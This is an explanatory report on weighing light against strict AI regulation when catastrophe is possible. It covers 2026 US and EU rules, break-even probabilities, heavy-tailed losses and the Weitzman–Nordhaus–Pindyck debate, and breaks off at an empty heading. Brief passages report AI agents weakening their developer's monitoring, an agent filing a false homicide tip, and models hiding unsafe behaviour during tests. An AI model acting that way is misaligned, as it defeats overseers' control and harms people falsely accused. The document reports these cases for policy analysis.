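# Costs and benefits of light and strict AI regulation when catastrophe is possible

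## What is being compared when light and strict AI regulation are weighed?

Cost-benefit analysis is a method for choosing between policies. An analyst lists what each policy would change, puts a money value on the gains and losses of everyone affected, and compares the total with that of a stated alternative. Governments have long used the method for rules on road safety and air pollution, where accidents and illnesses are common enough to count. It is harder to apply to artificial intelligence because some of the harms that AI rules aim to prevent would be enormous but have never happened and may never happen.

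The policies in dispute range from light-touch to strict regulation. Under a light-touch regime, developers may build and release AI systems without prior permission, subject to general law and their own voluntary commitments. Laissez-faire is the extreme form. Under a strict regime, the law imposes binding duties before or during development and release, such as testing, audits, licences or limits on pace, and penalises developers who breach them. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which advocates of laissez-faire point to the hands-off internet policy of the 1990s and the online economy that grew out of it, while advocates of precaution point to unregulated social media and the damage they think it did to mental health and democracy. Both are informal cost-benefit claims about light regulation, but the first omits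 the costs and the second omits the benefits.

### The parts of the calculation

Every analysis measures costs and benefits against a baseline, which is the world as the analyst expects it to develop without the new policy. The choice of baseline can therefore reverse the answer. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that the AI company Anthropic circulated that month. The bill would require registered outside evaluators to assess frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) and would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model in narrow circumstances. It would also override some state laws. The bill is stricter than no regulation, but it may be less strict than the state laws already in place. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that it could make dangerous models harder to block than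 they are now. Anthropic's head of federal affairs answered that the company would update the language on state laws and reconsider the risk thresholds.

The analyst then needs alternatives, preferably more than one. A licensing scheme might be better than doing nothing but worse than a cheaper audit requirement that prevents most of the same harm.

The costs of regulation include what firms spend on compliance and, often more important, the value of products that arrive late or never. The benefits are mostly avoided harms. Both include effects on society as a whole, not just the government's budget. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of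 that is extra tax revenue and that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Tax revenue is a transfer from taxpayers to the treasury, so any social gain comes from the additional output behind it. A full analysis would also subtract any harm that the state laws would have prevented.

To put a dollar value on the lives a policy saves, analysts use the value of a statistical life. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their own risk of death this year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. The value of a statistical life would then be $10 million, which is roughly the figure in much United States analysis. Economists infer it from surveys or from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs. It measures willingness to pay for small reductions in risk across many people, not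 the price at which a particular person would agree to die.

This example uses invented round numbers. A government considers requiring an airbag in each of the 10 million cars sold in one year. The baseline is the same cars without airbags. Each airbag costs $400, so the rule costs $4 billion, all of it at the time of sale. The airbags save 40 lives a year for the fifteen years that the cars stay on the road. Valued at $10 million each, those 600 lives come to $6 billion. The rule's benefits seem to exceed its costs by $2 billion.

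That sum treats a life saved in year fifteen as equal to a life saved now. Analysts normally reduce the value of later gains and losses by a discount rate r, so that an amount B arriving in t years has a present value of B / (1 + r)^t. At 3 per cent a year the airbag benefits shrink to about $4.8 billion and the rule still passes, but at 7 per cent they shrink to about $3.6 billion and it fails. When the benefit is unknown, analysts can instead calculate how large it would have to be for the rule to break even, which in this case is about 34 lives saved a year at a 3 per cent discount rate.

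Economists usually give two reasons for discounting. Money spent on airbags could have earned a return elsewhere, and people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. A standard formula for the discount rate, r = δ + ηg, makes the second reason explicit. δ is pure impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If δ is 1 per cent, g is 2 per cent and η is 1, the rate is 3 per cent.

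AI could push the discount rate in this formula up or down. If the technology succeeds, g could be far above 2 per cent, and future costs and benefits would count for less. After a catastrophe, consumption would be lower than it is now, so an extra dollar would be worth more then than today. The choice of rate matters a great deal over long periods. A loss of $1 trillion fifty years from now has a present value of about $228 billion at 3 per cent and $34 billion at 7 per cent.

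### From a promise to a pause

Between laissez-faire and the strictest regime lie instruments that governments can combine. In rough order of strictness:

- Voluntary commitments. A developer promises certain tests or controls, and no regulator can penalise it for breaking the promise.
- Disclosure. The law obliges the developer to publish its safety plan and test results and to report incidents, without fixing how safe a model must be.
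- Audits. An outsider checks whether the developer followed its plan or, in a more demanding form, tests the model itself.
- Liability. Courts make the developer pay after harm has occurred.
- Duties to reduce risk. The developer must bring risk down to an acceptable level, and a regulator may restrict a model that falls short.
- Licensing. Nobody may train or release a model above some threshold without prior permission.
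- A pause. Nobody may go beyond a given level of capability or computing power for a time.

Liability is hard to rank from light to strict because its effect depends on what a victim must prove. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that the Law Commission of England and Wales proposed in October 2026 to treat AI systems as products. In cases of exceptional evidential difficulty, the proposal would also presume a defect unless the producer shows otherwise. Such a rule could burden a developer more than a yearly audit.

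The scale also merges how much an arrangement demands with whether anyone can enforce it. The American arrangements of 2026 differ in how they combine the two.

### Existing rules at the end of 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a one-page voluntary agreement. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls that monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, outside auditors, and an independent board committee that reviews the audits. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". After meeting the signatories in early December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December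 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Three American states have gone further on enforcement but require less in some respects. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 place their main duties on large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. All three laws require a published safety framework and reports on new models and serious incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that SB 53 and RAISE leave outside evaluation optional and require developers only to disclose whether they used it. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit. That audit covers compliance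 with procedures, so a company with a dangerous model could pass if it had published and followed its safety framework.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to strict regulation. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

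| Arrangement | Main demands | Outside check | Sanction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Monitoring controls, internal team, board review | Auditor that the company hires | None | Signed September 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days | Optional | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar, with registration and incident reports within 72 hours | Optional | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | In force from January 2027 |
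| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours | Yearly audit of procedures | Civil penalties | In force from January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Risk assessment and reduction, security, incident reports | Commission may evaluate models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; limits on market access | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

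The sanctions differ more than the duties do. For a company with $50 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum European penalty is $1.5 billion. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* puts New York's highest penalty for a repeated violation at $3 million, which is one five-hundredth of that.

No federal statute overrides the state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. Since then, the attempts to override them have come from the executive branch. A December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, a legislative framework followed in March 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute.

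The original version of the FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in the House of Representatives, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that overrides only weaker state laws. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may advance the bill without her Republican co-author, who has not agreed to the changes. The American baseline could therefore change again in 2027, this time becoming stricter.

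None of these arrangements requires a licence or imposes a pause. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, and SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS finds that the stricter American proposals have failed, while those close to existing industry practice have become law. So an analysis that weighs laissez-faire against licensing compares two regimes that don't exist in the United States or the EU. Policymakers are deciding on smaller steps, such as adding a compulsory audit to a disclosure law.

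### Which losses count as catastrophic

The three state laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 people dead or injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident with one of a few listed causes. Most of those causes fall into three groups. In biological or chemical misuse, a person uses a model to help make a weapon. In cyber misuse, a model carries out or assists an attack, such as one on hospitals or a power grid. In loss of control, a system acts in ways that its developers and users can no longer direct or stop.

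Mild forms of the last have already occurred. Lau and colleagues record that OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had taken steps to weaken the company's monitoring. They also record that an Anthropic agent submitted a false homicide tip in Philadelphia. Neither incident came close to the legal threshold.

A fourth family, systemic failure, gets less attention in American law. If banks, utilities and hospitals all come to depend on the same few models, a shared fault could disable them all at once, without any attacker. The EU's broader definition includes disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm.

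The statutory threshold for a "catastrophe" is low, at fifty deaths, or $500 million at the usual value of a statistical life. More people than that die on American roads on an average day. Human extinction would mean about eight billion deaths, 160 million times the threshold. An analyst who includes a "catastrophe" in a calculation has to specify how many deaths they mean.

Ordinary harms such as fraud, biased hiring decisions and fake intimate images should be counted separately from catastrophe because existing methods handle them well, even though they can add up to more than $1 billion a year. They happen often enough to leave statistics, victims can complain or sue, and a legislature can correct a rule it gets wrong. One rule of this sort is the EU's ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, which took effect on 2 December 2026 according to The Brussels Times' *EU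 bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*. The ban would be just as valuable if the chance of an AI catastrophe were zero. If the two kinds of harm are counted together, supporters can credit a catastrophe law with reducing fraud that it never touches, and opponents can count the cost of rules on hiring software against it.

### The externality argument

Economists generally want to know why private decisions go wrong before they recommend a rule. For AI catastrophes, the usual reason is an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who decide. A developer collects most of the profit from releasing a model early, but if the model contributes to a pandemic, nearly all of the loss falls on people who had no part in the decision.

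Liability could in principle fix this by making the developer pay for the damage, but a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the developer has assets of $1 trillion, and extra testing would cut the yearly chance of the catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. The testing is worth $10 billion a year to society (0.1 per cent of $10 trillion). It is worth at most $1 billion a year to the developer, even if courts always held it liable, because it can lose no more than its $1 trillion. If the testing costs $3 billion a year, it is worth doing for society but not for the shareholders. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The gap between the value to society and the value to the developer grows with the size of the loss, and if humanity went extinct, no court would be left to award damages. Compulsory insurance narrows the gap only as far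 as insurers can pay.

For ordinary harms the problem is much smaller. In October 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in civil penalties over deceptive statements about privacy and other practices. Meta says it will appeal, but a large technology company can conceivably pay a penalty of that size. A person can therefore consistently favour general law for fraud and binding rules for bioweapons.

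The argument has limits, because executives and engineers would suffer in a catastrophe too, and companies have reputations to protect. These motives encourage care, though competition between developers weakens their effect. Anthropic warned prospective investors in its October 2026 share filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can take that warning into account in the price they pay for shares, whereas everyone else bears the same risk without having been asked.

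Benefits spill over as well. A developer whose model speeds up drug research captures only part of the value of the new drugs, so if a rule delays the model, society loses more than the developer's profit. The externality argument shows that developers will spend too little on safety, but strict regulation may still not improve the outcome, because the spillover benefits it destroys may be larger than the spillover harms it prevents.

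Regulators also have failures. Carvão and colleagues cite the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that concentrated industries tend to bend regulation to their interests, since they care more about each rule than scattered consumers do. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has made a similar complaint about AI, warning against companies that use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. A fair comparison is therefore between the market as it works and the regulator as it would probably work, including the failures of both.

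## How does a rare catastrophe change the calculation?

A catastrophe enters a cost-benefit analysis as an expected loss, which is its probability multiplied by the damage it would cause. The example below uses invented numbers, with all sums already discounted to present value.

A country has a light-touch regime and considers replacing it with a strict one for ten years. The strict regime would cost C = $0.5 trillion in compliance and delayed products, and it would avoid ordinary harms, such as fraud, worth A = $0.1 trillion. Under the light-touch regime there is a probability p that AI causes a catastrophe at some point in the decade. The catastrophe would cost L = $50 trillion, a little under half of one year's world output. The strict regime removes a share e = 0.4 of the probability, which leaves 0.6p. Its net benefit is:

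A + peL − C

Without the catastrophe, the strict regime loses $0.4 trillion and the country should keep the rules it has. With the catastrophe included, the strict regime gains a further p × $20 trillion. The two regimes come out equal at the break-even probability:

p* = (C − A) / (eL) = 0.4 / 20 = 2 per cent

| Probability of catastrophe over the decade | Expected loss avoided ($ trillion) | Net benefit of the strict regime ($ trillion) |
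|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 | −0.38 |
| 1% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 5% | 1.0 | +0.6 |
| 10% | 2.0 | +1.6 |

On these numbers, strict rules would produce a net loss of $0.2 trillion even with a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $50 trillion, because they cost half a trillion dollars and remove less than half of the risk.

### What the break-even depends on

The figure of $50 trillion could stand for lost output. Suppose instead that the catastrophe would kill 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States. At $10 million per statistical life, L becomes $3,400 trillion and the break-even probability falls to about 0.03 per cent, or one in 3,400. At p = 0.1 per cent, the strict regime then gains $0.96 trillion instead of losing $0.38 trillion. Two analysts could agree on the probability of a catastrophe and on how well the rules work, and still reach opposite conclusions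 because one counts output and the other counts lives. Published estimates of p differ by more than the two break-even probabilities do.

The larger figure is more than a hundred times the yearly output of the United States, so nobody could pay it. The value of a statistical life applies only to small reductions in risk. Near the break-even point the reductions are small, and the strict regime has to be worth about $1,200 per person over ten years, which is a plausible sum. At p = 10 per cent, the same multiplication implies that each person would pay $400,000, which most people don't have. The formula is therefore fairly reliable when the decision is close, but it exaggerates the benefit when the risk is high.

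Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, applied this kind of arithmetic to disasters in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), quotes Posner's definition of a catastrophe as an event that people think very improbable but that would do harm so great and sudden as to seem "discontinuous with the flow of events" before it. The probability of such an event is often unknown, and one of Posner's answers was to run the calculation backwards, a method he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. An analyst divides what a government spends on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, which gives the probability implied by the spending. In the invented example, a government that rejects the strict regime acts as if p were below 2 per cent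 if it counts output, or below 0.03 per cent if it counts lives. The method makes the government state its belief about p but can't show whether that belief is right.

The share of the risk that a rule removes, e, deserves as much scrutiny as p. If e is zero, the strict regime loses $0.4 trillion however probable or large the catastrophe is. If e is negative, the regime increases the risk, which could happen if it pushed development towards less careful firms or delayed AI tools that defend against cyberattacks and pandemics. At p = 5 per cent, a regime with e = −0.1 loses $0.65 trillion when L is $50 trillion and $17.4 trillion when L is $3,400 trillion.

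As L grows, C and A matter less and the answer depends more on whether e is above or below zero. A very large catastrophe therefore supports strict rules only if they reduce the risk, and it counts against rules that increase it. An analyst who isn't sure whether a proposal would reduce or increase the risk can use the probability-weighted average of e. If there is a 60 per cent chance that e is 0.4 and a 40 per cent chance that it is −0.2, the average is 0.16. With L at $50 trillion, the break-even probability is then 5 per cent, compared with 2 per cent if e is certain to be 0.4.

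The strict regime can also pay for itself by removing very little of the risk. At p = 1 per cent and L = $3,400 trillion, it needs to remove only 1.2 per cent, though with L at $50 trillion it would have to remove 80 per cent. Someone who opposes strict rules because they would help only a little has to explain why that isn't enough, given the size of the loss they assume.

### Heavy-tailed losses

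The example assumes the catastrophe can have only one size, but an AI accident could kill ten people, ten thousand or everyone. The average loss depends on how fast accidents become rarer as they get larger.

With the familiar bell curve they become rarer very fast. Conte and Kelly (2021), in a survey of environmental economics, point out that a result more than three standard deviations above the average turns up only 0.13 per cent of the time. Heavy-tailed distributions, which this literature usually calls fat-tailed, decline much more slowly. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a loss exceeds x is:

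P(loss > x) = (m / x)^α

A lower tail index, α, means a heavier tail. If α is 2, losses above $2 billion are a quarter as common as losses above $1 billion. If α is 1, they are half as common, so the larger size exactly offsets the lower frequency. Each doubling of the loss size then adds the same amount to the average, and because the model has no upper limit on losses, the average is infinite. The average is finite only if α exceeds 1, in which case it equals αm / (α − 1), where m is the smallest loss the analyst counts.

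Even when the average loss is finite, a few events can account for most of it. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with tail index α, the worst fraction q of events accounts for a share q^(1 − 1/α) of the expected loss. An analyst who ignored the worst 1 per cent of events as too unlikely to matter would leave out 10 per cent of the expected loss when α is 2, about 22 per cent when it is 1.5, and about 66 per cent when it is 1.1.

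Climate economics has faced the same problem. Quiggin (2018), in *why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes about half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls "extremely unlikely", meaning they have a probability of 5 per cent or less. He adds that most of the risks people insure against, such as a car crash or an early death in any given year, are extremely unlikely in the same sense.

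Heavy tails also make a record without catastrophes weak evidence of a low average loss. Suppose that one accident happens each year, that m is $1 billion and that α is 1.1. The true average loss is then $11 billion a year. About 82 per cent of twenty-year periods contain no accident from the worst 1 per cent. Losses in those periods average about $3.8 billion a year, roughly a third of the true figure, and nobody could tell from the record alone that it was too low. If α were 2, losses in such periods would be only 9 per cent below their true average.

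A single all-or-nothing catastrophe is even harder to judge from experience. Someone who thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent per decade should, after ten years without a catastrophe, lower their confidence in the higher figure from 50 per cent to about 47 per cent. A decade without a catastrophe hardly helps to show whether p is above or below a break-even point of 2 per cent, although it does rule out very high values, and near misses would add information. For AI, the record also mostly concerns weaker systems than those a new law would govern.

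More data about ordinary outcomes may not help much either. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, the MIT economist Pindyck (2010) compared a heavy-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution for global warming this century, chosen so that both gave about a 10 per cent chance of warming by more than 4.5°C. The chance of more than 10°C was 0.67 per cent with the thin tail and 4.1 per cent with the heavy one. The chance of more than 20°C was 0.0045 per cent with the thin tail and 1.7 per cent, nearly 400 times as high, with the heavy one. Pindyck knew of no data that could show which distribution was right.

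### The dismal theorem

In a 2009 article, Weitzman turned this difficulty into a mathematical result he called the dismal theorem. He was writing about climate change, but the argument applies to any disaster that could destroy most of what people have. He compared consumption now, set at 1, with consumption c in the distant future, and considered how much people would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit of consumption then.

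1. **Nobody knows the spread.** Suppose that the logarithm of c follows a bell curve. If economists knew how wide the curve was, disastrous falls in consumption would be so rare that the answer would be an ordinary finite number. In reality they have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations.
2. **Beliefs therefore have a heavy tail.** A careful analyst averages over all the widths that the data allow. The result is a different curve, called Student's t, which looks almost the same in the middle. Far out, its probabilities shrink only as a power of the size of the fall, much like a Pareto distribution. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them turns it back into the tail of a bell curve.
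3. **People care more and more about each further loss.** In the standard model an extra dollar is worth c^(−η), where η is the same measure of how fast money loses value as people get richer that appears in the discount rate. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much when consumption halves, and 10,000 times as much when it falls to 1 per cent of today's level.
4. **Willingness to pay has no limit.** As the logarithm of consumption falls, the value of an extra dollar rises exponentially, while the probability shrinks only as a power. The exponential always wins in the end. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is infinite, and people should be willing to give up nearly everything now to get it.

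The discount rate, which dominates most arguments about the distant future, can't rescue the calculation. Any positive fraction of infinity is still infinite.

Weitzman made the model finite by assuming a floor below which consumption can't fall without ending civilisation. He tied the floor to a number λ, which resembles the value of a statistical life. It measures how much people would pay, as a multiple of their consumption, per unit of reduction in the probability of death or the end of civilisation. He put it at about 100 times consumption per head for one person's life, but it might be 1,000 or far more for civilisation as a whole. He proved that the expected value of an extra future dollar grows without limit as λ does, no matter how many observations are collected. He did not recommend spending everything in response to this result.

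With η at 2, Weitzman's formulas imply that people would give up a share pλ / (1 + pλ) of consumption to remove a probability p of the end. His example sets p at 0.5 per cent and λ at 1,000, which gives 83 per cent of consumption. If λ is 100 instead, the share is 33 per cent. At a probability of 0.01 per cent, the same two values of λ give 9 per cent and 1 per cent. The share is finite in every case, but it varies widely with λ, which Weitzman thought nobody could know to better than a factor of ten.

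Weitzman took this dependence on λ to be the practical lesson. Analysts can always remove the infinity by cutting off the tail or capping the damage, but their result then depends on where they set the cutoff or cap. He objected most to treating small and imprecise probabilities as zero. In his model, the vaguer the probability of an extreme event, the more the event should count. He conceded that he didn't know how much extra caution the theorem called for.

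### The replies of Nordhaus and Pindyck

William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who built one of the main economic models of climate change, replied within months. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009), he accepted that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. A longer version, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), challenges the theorem's assumptions one at a time.

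Weitzman's uncapped model places infinite value on avoiding ruin. If a killer asteroid might hit the Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion, the model implies that humanity should pay, whether the chance of impact is one in ten billion or one in a number with a million zeros. Real societies don't behave like that, and few people think they should. They accept a tiny chance of disaster when removing it would be ruinously expensive, just as individuals accept a tiny chance of death when they cross a road.

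A heavy tail also isn't enough on its own to produce an infinite result. In a simplified version of the model, Nordhaus gave the heavy tail to consumption itself, whereas Weitzman had given it to the logarithm of consumption. With this change, the result is infinite only if the tail is very heavy or people are very averse to risk. To check whether historical disasters have such heavy tails, Nordhaus collected data on falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15 per cent in 11 per cent of the periods, mostly because of wars and commodity price shocks. The tail index for these disasters was about 4.2. He calculated that even with a heavier tail, at an index of 3, risk aversion (η) would have to be at least 4 to produce an infinite result, which is higher than economists normally observe.

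This evidence is less reassuring than it looks. In the worst cases, where output fell by more than 70 per cent, the index was only 2.4, though that estimate has a wide margin of error and relies heavily on Liberia. With that index, the required η drops to about 3.4, which is within the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck describes as usual in economics. National disasters are also an imperfect guide to global ones, because a ruined country can trade with its neighbours and receive aid from them.

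Nordhaus's most useful objection for regulation is that the dismal theorem does not evaluate policies. It shows that the expected loss could be infinite, but a government needs to know how much of that loss a particular measure would prevent. If nothing can stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect the budget for asteroid defense. Likewise, in the invented example L is multiplied by e, so when e is zero, even a huge L adds nothing to the benefit of a rule.

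Pindyck accepted that distributions for climate damage may well be heavy-tailed, but he disputed the assumption that an extra dollar becomes infinitely valuable as people approach starvation. He argued that its value should become very large but stay finite, perhaps leveling off at the value of a statistical life, or at some large multiple of it if future generations are at stake. With any such limit, the calculation no longer gives an infinite result, even if the tail is heavy.

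He then showed that a thin tail can justify more spending than a heavy one. In his model, warming of T degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level, and η is 2. The table uses his formulas to give the expected value of an extra dollar under each of the two distributions described above, relative to its value without warming.

| Point at which the value of an extra dollar stops rising | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
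|---|---|---|
| Consumption at 1/6 of normal (5°C) | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| Consumption at 1/16 of normal (15°C) | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| Never | 13 | Infinite |

The thin-tailed distribution gives the higher figure in the first row because Pindyck matched the two distributions at 4.5°C, which leaves the thin-tailed one with a higher probability of moderate warming. It puts the chance of more than 2°C at 36 per cent, against 23 per cent for the fat-tailed one. Moderate losses dominate the calculation when the cap is low, but extreme losses dominate when it is high.

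Finally, he argues that people have a limited budget for avoiding catastrophes. Suppose they would pay 10 per cent of national income to avoid a climate catastrophe if it were the only threat. Twelve such threats at 10 per cent each would take 120 per cent of income, so people must be willing to pay less for each. AI was already among the threats discussed in Weitzman's 2009 list of possible disasters, which included "runaway computer systems", and in Nordhaus's 2010 paper, which mentioned "robotic enslavement". An estimate of what society should spend on AI safety is therefore too high if it ignores what the same people would pay to prevent pandemics and nuclear war.

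The three economists' views ended up closer than the name "dismal theorem" suggests. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found "no universal rule" for when cost-benefit analysis applies. Pindyck argued that governments should act if a near-existential threat is "not totally improbable" and something can be done about it, and that this conclusion doesn't require a theorem about tails. The critics won the argument against an infinite value of survival, but Weitzman's warning about the cap still holds, because a finite value can justify giving up anything from 1 per cent of consumption to more than 80 per cent.

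### Does AI meet the theorem's conditions?

AI meets the theorem's assumption of scarce evidence more clearly than it meets the others. Weitzman distinguished two kinds of knowledge that can thin a tail: observations of similar events and prior reasons to think that damage has a limit. Astronomers have plenty of observations of asteroids, since they can track orbits and count past collisions. Weitzman saw a prior reason for genetically modified crops, because natural selection has already tried countless mutations and few artificial ones would survive in the wild. He thought there was little of either kind of knowledge for climate change.

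Nordhaus could use 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide has an upper limit, but there are no past cases of AI more capable than people. Some people expect the damage from any AI failure to be limited because physical bottlenecks, human resistance and competing AI systems would contain it. Others think a sufficiently capable system could get round all of these. In 2009 Weitzman felt that climate change was a more pressing case than the other disasters on his list, but he called this "little more than raw intuition", and he was writing long before current AI systems existed.

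AI poses a testing problem that asteroids don't. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) notes that advanced models may hide unsafe behaviour during tests, which makes a passed test weaker evidence than a passed crash test for a car. In a pilot review of ten research papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its main claim, though the sample is tiny and one person coded it. The paper also describes the field as facing sparse evidence and fat-tailed risk, but it assumes the fat tail and doesn't estimate a distribution, so it can't supply a tail index.

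There is at least a plausible way that AI could cause very large losses. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) studies what happens when many AI agents run on the same underlying model. Suppose that 1,000 banks each use an agent that has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If the agents fail independently, about ten banks fail each year, and more than thirty almost never do. If they all share one model and one fault, there are usually no failures, but about once in a hundred years all 1,000 banks fail together. The average is ten failures a year in both cases, but in the second the record looks excellent until the disaster, and then no banks are left to absorb the shock.

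Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in their own names, prove that adding more agents can't reduce the shared risk in their model. Because their parameters are illustrative, the model shows how a tail could arise but not how heavy it is. A shared fault also doesn't produce an infinite average, because at most 1,000 banks can fail.

The same limit applies to AI as a whole, so the theorem doesn't fit here. It holds only if losses or the value of survival can grow without end. Human extinction would take eight billion lives, a finite loss of $80,000 trillion at $10 million each. In the invented example, that lowers the break-even probability to about one in 80,000. Analysts who also count the people who would never be born can get a far lower probability, but they have no agreed point at which to stop counting. This is Weitzman's problem with λ again, a disagreement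 about values that more research on AI wouldn't resolve.

Extinction has a definite size, so its effect on the calculation depends on its probability and the value of survival. The exact shape of the probability distribution's tail matters more for smaller disasters, which might kill thousands of people or hundreds of millions.

Nordhaus describes AI better than the theorem does. He separates problems in which the tail is irrelevant from two kinds in which it matters. Under strong tail dominance, the best policy keeps changing as the analyst includes rarer events, like a building code that requires houses to be further from a fault line each time someone considers a bigger earthquake. Under weak tail dominance, rare events matter a great deal, but the best policy eventually stops changing. AI probably has weak tail dominance for anyone who accepts some cap on the value of survival. Cost-benefit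 analysis still works in that case if the analyst includes the rare outcomes and reports how the result changes with p, e and the cap. A government that cannot estimate even a rough range for p may prefer rules such as minimax regret, which need no probabilities.

### What if the benefits are heavy-tailed too?

Asteroids have no upside, and climate models usually treat the benefits of burning carbon as ordinary economic growth. But AI might bring benefits far outside past experience, such as cures for most diseases or a large and lasting rise in growth. If a strict regime delays or prevents some of these benefits, its cost C also has a heavy tail.

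Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI has a 5 per cent chance of producing a windfall worth $50 trillion and that the strict regime forfeits 40 per cent of it. This adds an expected cost of $1 trillion, which turns the strict regime's net benefit of $0.6 trillion at p = 5 per cent into a net loss of $0.4 trillion. An analysis that includes only the improbable disaster or only the improbable windfall is therefore biased from the start.

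A dollar gained in a windfall is worth less than a dollar lost in a disaster, however. In the model with η at 2, halving everyone's consumption reduces welfare by as much as unlimited riches would increase it. The strong aversion to loss that drives the dismal theorem also limits how much getting richer can be worth, so anyone who uses a high η for the disaster can't count a windfall at its full dollar value. With η at 1 there is no such limit, and doubling consumption exactly offsets halving it. This is why η has a large role in growth models that include extinction risk.

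The ceiling does not apply to lives saved. If a death in a catastrophe is valued at $10 million, so is a death from cancer that an earlier cure would have prevented. In the version of the example with 340 million lives at stake, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI would lead to treatments that save a million lives a year. If the strict regime delays them by two years, the expected loss is 200,000 lives, or $2 trillion, and the break-even probability rises from about 0.03 to 0.18 per cent. If the treatments were certain to arrive, it would be 1.5 per cent. The case for light regulation is therefore much stronger when it rests on medicine than on profits or output, and it depends on how long the rules would delay the cures.

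In the extreme case, both tails are so heavy that the expected gain and the expected loss are infinite. Infinity minus infinity is undefined, so the calculation can't rank the two regimes. Weitzman raised a version of this problem when he asked how to compare the bad tail of climate change with the bad tails of its proposed remedies, such as nuclear power and geoengineering. An advocate of strict AI rules who relies on an unlimited loss has to explain why an opponent can't rely on an unlimited gain, or on an unlimited loss that the rules themselves might cause.

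## How likely is an AI catastrophe, and how good are the estimates?

To estimate p, the probability of catastrophe under light rules, analysts rely on the judgement of people who study AI or have a good forecasting record. The estimates range from less than 0.1 per cent to more than 50 per cent, but they are often answers to different questions.

### The main estimates

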